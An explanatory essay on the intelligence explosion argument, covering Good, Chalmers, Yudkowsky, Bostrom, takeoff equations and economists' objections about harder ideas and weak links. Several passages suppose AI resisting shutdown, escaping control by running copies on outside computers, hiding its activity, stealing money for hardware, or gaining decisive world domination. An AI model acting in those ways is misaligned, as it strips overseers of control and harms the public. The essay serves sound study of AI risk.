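# The intelligence explosion argument: would superintelligence be hard to stop if intelligence is ranked task by task?

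## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought human intelligence would then fall far behind. Companies now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of AI systems, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have returned to Good's reasoning to see which parts hold.

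In outline the argument has four steps:

1. A machine comes to match people at designing AI systems.
2. That machine designs a better one, which is also better at designing AI.
3. Each round helps the next enough to bring a rapid rise in machine intelligence.
4. The result is hard to stop.

Much of the dispute is about whether machines that design better machines would speed up progress enough to cause an explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that even if machines do all the research, progress may eventually stall because new ideas get harder to find, or because research runs short of something that clever machines cannot supply. A feedback loop alone is weak evidence that an explosion will follow. Better computer chips have powered better chip-design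 tools for decades without causing one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but think AI may differ in how much of the work machines take over. If AI systems do a growing share of research tasks, each improvement speeds up a growing share of the work behind the next one.

### Two senses of "hard to stop"

"Hard to stop" can describe AI progress, which might keep speeding up even if nobody adds researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The phrase can also describe an AI system that people cannot overrule or switch off, perhaps because copies of it run on computers that its makers do not control.

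Either of these claims could be true without the other. Suppose a company's research speeds up year after year with the same staff and hardware. The process needs nothing further from outside, but the directors could still cut the power, or a government could order them to. Cunningham and colleagues also say that political and social barriers could halt an acceleration that is technically able to sustain itself. Conversely, a system could escape its operators' control after twenty years of slow, steady progress, without an intelligence explosion.

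A runaway process would still make an uncontrollable system more likely, though a growth curve cannot show by how much. Chan and colleagues argue that a fast rise would leave people less time to find and fix faults, and that people who have stopped doing the research would gradually lose the skill to find them.

### Smarter at what?

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical colleagues. Ana does the firm's accounts in half the time Ben needs and makes fewer mistakes. Ben can calm a furious customer, while Ana usually makes the customer angrier. Which of them ranks first therefore depends on the task. We can say who is smarter overall once we decide how much accounts count against customers, but no fact about Ana or Ben determines that weighting.

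The same problem arises for machines, and it is worse because their strengths are so uneven. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety, while OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people would have to agree on how to weight different capabilities to rank all AI systems in a single order, and they do not. Some do not accept capability as the measure at all. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new things, so a machine that does more after vastly more training is not necessarily more intelligent.

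Good's definition avoids the weighting problem because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual task ranks highest whatever the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which nearly avoids the problem too. But a machine might become good enough at AI research to start the self-improvement loop long before it was better than people at everything, and the loop might then improve it mainly at AI research.

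So anyone who calls a machine "smarter than us" needs to say at which tasks. To design a better AI, a machine has to be good at AI research. To resist a shutdown, it has to be good at other things, such as breaking into computers, hiding what it is doing or persuading people. Showing that a machine would be better than us at research doesn't show that it would be better at resisting shutdown, so the second claim needs its own argument.

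### What goes into AI research

The systems are mostly large models, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers by working through data. Researchers test changes to the design, the data or the training procedure that might make the resulting model better or cheaper. They discard most of these changes and use the rest in the next model.

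This work uses computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute is used for the run that produces the finished model, and that run can take three months or more. Experimental compute is used for the trials beforehand. Inference compute is used to run a model once it exists. Companies now use some of their inference compute for AI systems that do research, so part of their computing bill pays for research labor, as salaries do.

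Final training runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the final run as the last step in a long and expensive search. For OpenAI in 2024, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 per cent for final runs and 90 per cent for experiments, counting as an experiment any training that did not directly affect a released product. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year, and Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their compute goes on inference for research. The only public clue Cunningham and colleagues mention is from July 2026, when OpenAI said that internal coding's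 share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months, but OpenAI did not give the share itself.

The last two items on the list are data and researchers. Training data used to be mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, models now also generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, which works well where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

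Better algorithms let a company do more with the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues measure this as algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is why many authors concentrate on a *software-driven* intelligence explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues add that a better model can be used for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

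### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$ is $\partial \log Y / \partial \log X$. If one per cent more researchers yields half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as the number of researchers grows, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its discoveries.

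It may not stay there, and the usual reason is that inputs depend on one another. Two inputs are substitutes if one can stand in for the other, and complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. If automated researchers and experimental compute are good substitutes, a million artificial researchers could get by with fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. If they are strong complements, most of those researchers would be waiting for a free machine. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure which is closer to the truth in AI research have so far been inconclusive.

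A numerical example illustrates the small model of complements in their paper. Suppose that a training process has two necessary stages, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts that stage's compute use tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Someone who measured only that stage after a hundredfold cut would see great progress, but the total would still be 50.5 units. Even if the stage needed no compute at all, the whole process would still need half as much as before.

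### The shapes of growth

Whether a rise counts as explosive depends on what happens to its *rate*. The table has three invented series, all starting from 100.

| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 20%, 17%, 14%, 12.5% |
| Exponential | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 20% every year |
| Faster than exponential | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |

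The slowing series still rises by 20 every year, but its percentage growth falls because 20 is a smaller share of a larger total. The faster-than-exponential series starts behind and finishes well ahead.

A standard equation covers all three shapes. Let $A$ be the level of the technology and $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves, and suppose $\dot{A} = kA^p$, where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $p$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which improvement speeds up when the technology gets one per cent better. Growth is slower than exponential if $p$ is below 1, exponential if $p$ is exactly 1, and faster than exponential if $p$ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the same threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With outside inputs held fixed, the elasticity of improvement with respect to the existing level, summed over all the feedback loops, has to exceed 1.

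When $p$ is above 1, this equation also sends $A$ to infinity by a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers, which run on computers, double the speed of those computers in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit within four years of the start. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by a definite date. If the yearly rates in the table's last row kept climbing by ten points a year, the total would become enormous but would be finite at every date. He is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity would reach infinity, since some limit would presumably stop it first.

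The shape of progress, however, depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of progress in chess is better. There is no agreed way even to rank general intelligence, so a claim that it is growing exponentially means little without a stated measure.

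### What counts as an explosion

Authors define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

The same events can count as an explosion under one definition but not the other. Ord considers a world in which AI makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress, but the curve otherwise keeps its old shape. That is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, and Ord thinks it would bring many of the dangers, but nothing goes to infinity. A measure can also reach infinity with very little upheaval. For example, a system that stops making mistakes at one narrow kind of task has an infinite average time between mistakes.

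Self-sustaining acceleration is also a distinct concept. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It can't be sufficient, because growth that rose from 20 to 21 per cent a year without outside help would count as self-sustaining acceleration but not as an explosion.

In earlier work on economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew a similar distinction, which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, as in the 10, 20, 30 per cent series. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in Solomonoff's example of shrinking doubling times.

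"Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term. Broadly, it means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Two researchers at METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, who co-wrote the economics paper, write in a note that some people apply the phrase to any feedback at all, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely on its own, and in June 2026 they wrote that "we are not there yet". Someone who applies the phrase to any feedback can say, on the same evidence, that it has been happening for years.

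## The classic case: Good, Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

### Good's inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the explosion one paragraph and spent most of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. He thought people would have to understand human thought better before they could build his all-surpassing "ultraintelligent" machine. In his opening sentence, he claimed that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

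That paragraph skips a step. A machine could beat every person at designing machines and still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step. He reasons that if people designed the machine, it can't be better than the best machine people are able to design. Because it is a better designer than people, it could design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies. This gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but not yet an explosion, because the improvements could be tiny or could shrink from one machine to the next.

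Good called his machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers drops this condition when he quotes the paragraph. So Good hoped that the machine would help us control it, and did not argue that it would be hard to stop. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge objected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

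### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers gives "AI" a special meaning, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
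3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

Chalmers offers two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as intelligently as a person. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments give better support for AI being possible than for any particular date. Chalmers knew how many optimistic forecasts had failed. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

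The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, does look extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. But the definition requires that a method be easy to improve, so anyone who calls machine learning extendible is assuming that it stays easy to improve at human level.

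Chalmers supports the last step, from AI+ to AI++, with a more formal version of Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio δ, and each system can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio. After $n$ further generations the gain is at least $\delta^n$, which eventually passes any fixed level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough.

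The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says it might fail because there is an upper limit to intelligence, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that last case every machine would design a better one, as Good said, but intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

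Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of these. He replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what someone designs. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person in his place would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence for proportionality, because it compares two people at one moment in history, when the idea of a computer was within reach. The next idea might have been much harder. Chalmers's stronger point is that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence.

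Proportionality also does not determine how fast the generations follow one another. 49 generations would take about half a century at one a year, but less than a year at one a week. Chalmers gets "soon after" from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain and so will complete each round of design faster than people could.

In these arguments, intelligence is a single measurable quantity, though Chalmers also gives a version that needs only particular abilities. In that version, a machine might get better at programming without getting better at other important skills. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle.

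Chalmers thinks defeaters are a bigger threat to the explosion than diminishing returns or missing correlations. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of energy. Others are motives: people may decide against building AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating its own successor is not in its interests. Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be a motive. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then get there first. That is a reason to expect that nobody would stop the process, but it doesn't show that nobody could. Chalmers's own argument leaves both possibilities open, because every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters".

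### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated proportionality as a question of degree. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much more thinking power an AI gains when it uses its existing thinking power to develop better algorithms or to get faster or more computers.

He illustrates how much the exact return matters in a chain reaction with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was $k$, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The count grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If $k$ had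 been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium, but he sorts views about AI by their implied value of $k$:

- **Well below 1, a "fizzle".** Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing. Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
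- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI joins a world economy that already grows by reinvesting, and growth speeds up gradually. No single system matters much beside everyone else's work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **Well above 1, an "explosion".** One AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of many more servers, and puts each gain to work almost at once. Like the prompt neutrons, these gains don't have to wait, in this case for someone to build a new chip factory.

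Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is the more likely outcome, and much of his case rests on human evolution. Natural selection did not become a better designer as the animals it produced became cleverer, so the timing of past gains suggests how quickly further gains became harder to achieve. If each gain had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Humans also have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and he judges that in many important ways they get more than four times the benefit from it.

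Yudkowsky takes the growth of the brain as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. He doesn't take it as a measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain adds, so the evidence is indirect.

Agriculture, science and computers made people richer and better informed, which helped them make further advances, but nobody could use these gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than ours has been.

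The evolutionary evidence is weak, as he admits. He calls the species comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and considers the worry that *Homo erectus* looks like a milestone only because it is distant enough to have its own name. There is no agreed scale for comparing the size of the two gains. The fossils are also evidence only about gains up to human brains, and an explosion needs good returns well beyond that.

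Yudkowsky also argues from computer chips. Chips improved exponentially for decades while their designers' brains ran at a constant speed. If the designers themselves ran on chips, each improvement would speed up the next, as in Solomonoff's example of shrinking doubling times. Yudkowsky calls the exact arithmetic naive, but he thinks the direction is right. AI designers would bring no speed-up only if chip design became much harder just as they took over, which would be a strange coincidence. He also imagines minds that think a million times faster than ours. For them, the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours, so it would be odd to expect them to need the usual year and a half for their next chip. His figure covers only thinking, though, and such minds might still have to wait for factories and experiments.

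Other evidence on his list is less encouraging. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in search depth. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers every kind of investment in thinking, and that researchers should model the causes of each curve before choosing one as the precedent for AI. He treats the size of the return as an open problem.

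Yudkowsky deliberately leaves prevention out of that problem. He fears that otherwise people will dismiss an explosion because regulators would stop it, dismiss the regulators because an explosion is impossible, and never examine either claim. So he asks how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to and nobody interfered. He does note that an AI might find a way around an obstacle, unlike the uranium in Fermi's pile, which couldn't counteract a control rod.

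### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on how long the climb from human level to superintelligence would take. It centres on one equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is *optimization power*, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. Katja Grace (2014), a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, notes in *Superintelligence 6* that the equation is true by definition. If a team doubles its effort and the rate of progress stays the same, recalcitrance has doubled, whatever the reason. Any prediction has to come from further assumptions about how $O$ and $R$ change.

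Bostrom expects $O$ to rise in two stages. When a system reaches human level, its success attracts money and researchers. Later the system reaches the *crossover*, the point beyond which its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. From then on, as the system becomes more intelligent, more effort goes into improving it, which makes it more intelligent still.

Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Google's staff spend only a couple of minutes a day searching, perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working time. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, so they make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need to supply nearly everything its employees use, including the organisation of their thoughts, before a 10 per cent improvement in its products made them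 about 10 per cent more productive.

Bostrom calls the climb to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one. In an admiring review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) still found that Bostrom's book "hardly settles the issue".

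### Working the equation

Suppose $I = 1$ at crossover and the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes $dI/dt = gI$ for some constant $g$, and intelligence grows exponentially. If intelligence doubles every 18 months, $g$ is $\ln 2/18$, or about 0.0385 per month.

Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to $1/I$. Dividing by $1/I$ brings in another factor of $I$:

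$$\frac{dI}{dt} = gI^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{1}{1 - gt}$$

The solution goes to infinity at $t = 1/g$. We can take $g$ from the growth rate before crossover, when all the effort comes from outside and is constant. Because recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, growth in that period is exponential, and an 18-month doubling time again gives $g = \ln 2/18$ per month. That puts the asymptote about 26 months after crossover.

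That calculation assumes the outside researchers stop working at crossover. If they continue, and their constant effort equals the system's effort at $I = 1$, the equation is $dI/dt = gI(1 + I)$. The asymptote then comes $\ln 2/g$ after crossover, which is exactly 18 months. The table also includes a pessimistic case, in which the system works alone and recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. All times are in months after crossover.

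| Assumption | $I = 2$ | $I = 4$ | $I = 100$ | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalcitrance rises as $I$ | 26 | 78 | 2,571 | never |
| Recalcitrance is constant | 18 | 36 | 120 | never |
| Recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, system alone | 13 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 26 |
| Recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, outside effort continues | 7.5 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 18 |

So with the same $g$, a hundredfold gain takes from a year and a half to more than two centuries. None of these is a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. In the two cases that reach infinity, though, $I$ goes from 100 to infinity within about eight days.

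An asymptote can also be far off. If recalcitrance falls only as $1/I^{0.1}$, the equation for a system working alone is $dI/dt = gI^{1.1}$, the earlier growth equation with $p = 1.1$. Its solution still reaches infinity, but only after more than 21 years. The formula may fail long before then, but the calculation shows how much depends on the behaviour of recalcitrance, which nobody had measured.

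### Overhangs

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. One is a *hardware overhang*. If the first human-level system needs little computing power, its owners could buy far more and scale it up immediately. Another is a *content overhang*, the store of human writing that a machine could get through very quickly once it was able to read. Progress on algorithms might also suddenly become easy if only one key insight were missing. And we might not notice steady progress while the systems all still look stupid to us, since Bostrom thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

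Members of Grace's reading group were not convinced. One asked why a system that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers would probably have bought it earlier. The point about reading has held up, since language models learned from huge amounts of internet text on the way to their present abilities.

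Other members tried to defend the overhang arguments. Perhaps a system below human level can't read at all, so the library stays unused until the system reaches human level. But then the sudden ability to read needs an explanation. A human-level system might also earn or steal money for hardware, which would help a small team with little money much more than a well-funded government project.

Even an untouched overhang is a one-time gain, because a system that has read the existing text and filled the available computers needs another source of improvement. One commenter concluded that the case for a fast takeoff must depend on optimization power rising enormously. It will plausibly rise, since promising projects attract money, but projects often attract money without coming to drive most of their own improvement. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much the effort would grow or how far away the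 crossover is, and without those numbers the commenter saw no reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

Grace did a small check of whether extra funding speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy before seeing the figures. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found followed surprisingly straight lines. This is one example, and she had not looked into the reasons. It is evidence about the period before crossover, when the extra effort comes from people and money, and not about what happens once a machine does the work.

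### Argued and assumed

Grace also rebuilt Bostrom's chapter as ten steps, and she doubts that the result holds. She cites his pages for the claims that recalcitrance will probably fall or stay level at human level, that effort will rise, and that after crossover it will rise with the system's own ability. She cites no pages for three other claims that the argument needs:

- Effort stays high relative to recalcitrance until crossover.
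- A high ratio of effort to recalcitrance either causes explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is close.
- Recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

She thinks the most controversial claim is the one about what a high ratio leads to. Like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim about recalcitrance after crossover rules out improvement becoming too hard too soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad attacks such growth assumptions in both Chalmers and Bostrom.

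The table sorts the whole case in the same way.

| Step | What the authors argue from | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| People build a machine that matches them | The brain is a machine, and evolution made one | People can do it within centuries |
| That machine leads to a better one | Developers can extend learning methods | Extension stays easy at human level |
| Gains keep producing comparable gains | Human evolution, the history of chips, Turing | Returns hold up far beyond human level |
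| The rise is rapid | Fast hardware, and more effort after crossover | Crossover is near, and recalcitrance stays low |
| The result is hard to stop | A rapid rise leaves people little time to react | Nobody prevents the rise, and the system resists control |

The authors give the least support to the last row. Yudkowsky concludes from an AI's rapid rise that plans that rely on people reacting to it are unlikely to work in the long run, but he argues for that rise by assuming that nobody interferes with it. Bostrom discusses the resulting system's power in his next chapter, where he argues that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

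## Economists' objections: harder ideas and weak links

An intelligence explosion requires improvement to stay easy enough for long enough. Economists can check how well that assumption has held in older technologies, where they can count the researchers and measure the results. Their two main reasons for doubt are that new ideas tend to need more and more research effort, and that tasks machines can't do tend to limit the gains from automating the rest.

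### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

If a technology keeps growing at the same percentage rate while more and more people work on it, each researcher must be adding less to growth. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If that rise took place between 1971 and 2014, the dates Thorstad gives, research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

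Thorstad adds examples from drug research and farming. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. On his view, research gets harder because the remaining ideas are harder to find, so artificial researchers would face the same problem.

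*Should-Read*, a note on the website of the think tank Equitable Growth, questions how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. They use percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts for as much as going from a billion to two billion. Measured by transistors added, today's researchers achieve vastly more than their predecessors. Percentages are still the natural measure for asking whether exponential growth can continue, but the choice of measure matters for Bostrom's equation, as we'll see.

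Harder ideas slow growth without necessarily stopping it. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times in all. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If difficulty depends only on the density already reached, then holding research effort at its 1971 level would still have raised density about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold.

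The same figures can also support an argument for an explosion. Yudkowsky imagined that the chip designers themselves had run on chips. If doubling the density had doubled the research, five doublings of density would have supplied five doublings of effort where only one was needed. In growth models, the returns to research effort, $r$, would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1. That figure doesn't directly measure $r$ for AI research, which has its own estimates. But growth can be explosive even if ideas are getting harder to find, depending on how much harder they get.

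### When the workers are machines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a broader reply in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In most growth models, an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to add more people. If AI can do people's work, the economy can also use its output to add AI workers, and it can grow faster than exponentially even when research has strongly diminishing returns.

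In a hypothetical economy, machines do all the work, including research and building more machines. At first, the number of machines doubles every ten years. Technology doubles only each time the number of machines quadruples, so ideas are rapidly getting harder to find. After twenty years, the number of machines has quadrupled and technology has doubled, so each machine builds twice as fast. The next quadrupling takes ten years, the one after that five, and so on. As in Solomonoff's example, the infinite series fits into a finite period, here forty years.

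Our economy doesn't behave like this, because production needs people and doubling output does not double the population. The reply therefore depends on machines that can replace people at everything, or nearly everything, and on enough energy and materials to keep building them. The process is also slower than the one Good described, because factories have to build the machines. A software company that holds its hardware fixed can't grow this way and needs high returns to research instead.

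### Weak links

Being good at nearly everything may not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential but hard to improve. They take the idea from the economist William Baumol, who noticed that the parts of an economy that improve slowly tend to take up a growing share of its spending. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives television sets and food as examples of things that became cheap, and healthcare and education as things that didn't. People still need nurses, however cheap televisions become.

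Suppose people spend half their money on products from an industry whose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year and half on products from one that never improves. Overall productivity grows by about 5 per cent a year. As productivity gains make the first industry's products cheaper, its share of spending falls. Once the share is down to a tenth, the same 10 per cent improvement adds only 1 per cent to overall productivity.

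The limit is easiest to see when tasks run in sequence. Suppose Ana prepares a report in ten steps that take an hour each, and AI takes over nine of them and does them instantly. Each report now takes one hour instead of ten, so her output rises tenfold. It can't rise further, because no improvement to the nine steps will shorten the tenth. In general, if AI removes a fraction $f$ of the original time, output rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Removing half the time doubles output, and removing 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. Output remains limited unless AI removes all of the time.

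In Thorstad's version of this example, which he credits to Aghion and colleagues, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's *processes*. The tenfold limit holds only if those processes take up nine-tenths of the running time. If they take up half of it, the limit is twofold.

Even a tenfold limit would allow a large speedup. If the ten steps made up AI research, each year would bring a decade of progress, as in the world Ord describes.

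### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on weak links for the whole economy. In simplified form, their production function is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y$ is total output and $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$. The number $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. At $\sigma = 1/2$ the formula becomes $1/Y = \sum 1/Y_i$, which is the arithmetic of Ana's report. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the weak links bind even harder.

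They then suppose that machines become *infinitely* productive at work that now accounts for a share $s$ of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of $(1/(1-s))^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. The table gives this factor for three values of $s$.

| Work that machines do with infinite productivity | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
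| Cognitive work, one third | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The top row surprises people who expect AI to transform the economy by writing software. In the bottom row, the answer ranges from under four to eight thousand depending on $\sigma$, which is a reason to be cautious about the method. Economists can estimate $\sigma$ only from economies in which people did much of the work.

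The formula also assumes that the remaining tasks keep the same workers as before, which is pessimistic because people who lose cognitive jobs could do other work. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and were just as good at them, the 19 per cent gain in the middle row would rise to about 48 per cent, which is still far from an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread. Machines improve as ideas accumulate, they take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people, and higher output pays for more research. But new ideas also become harder to find. With the values the model takes from Bloom and colleagues, when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times the research effort.

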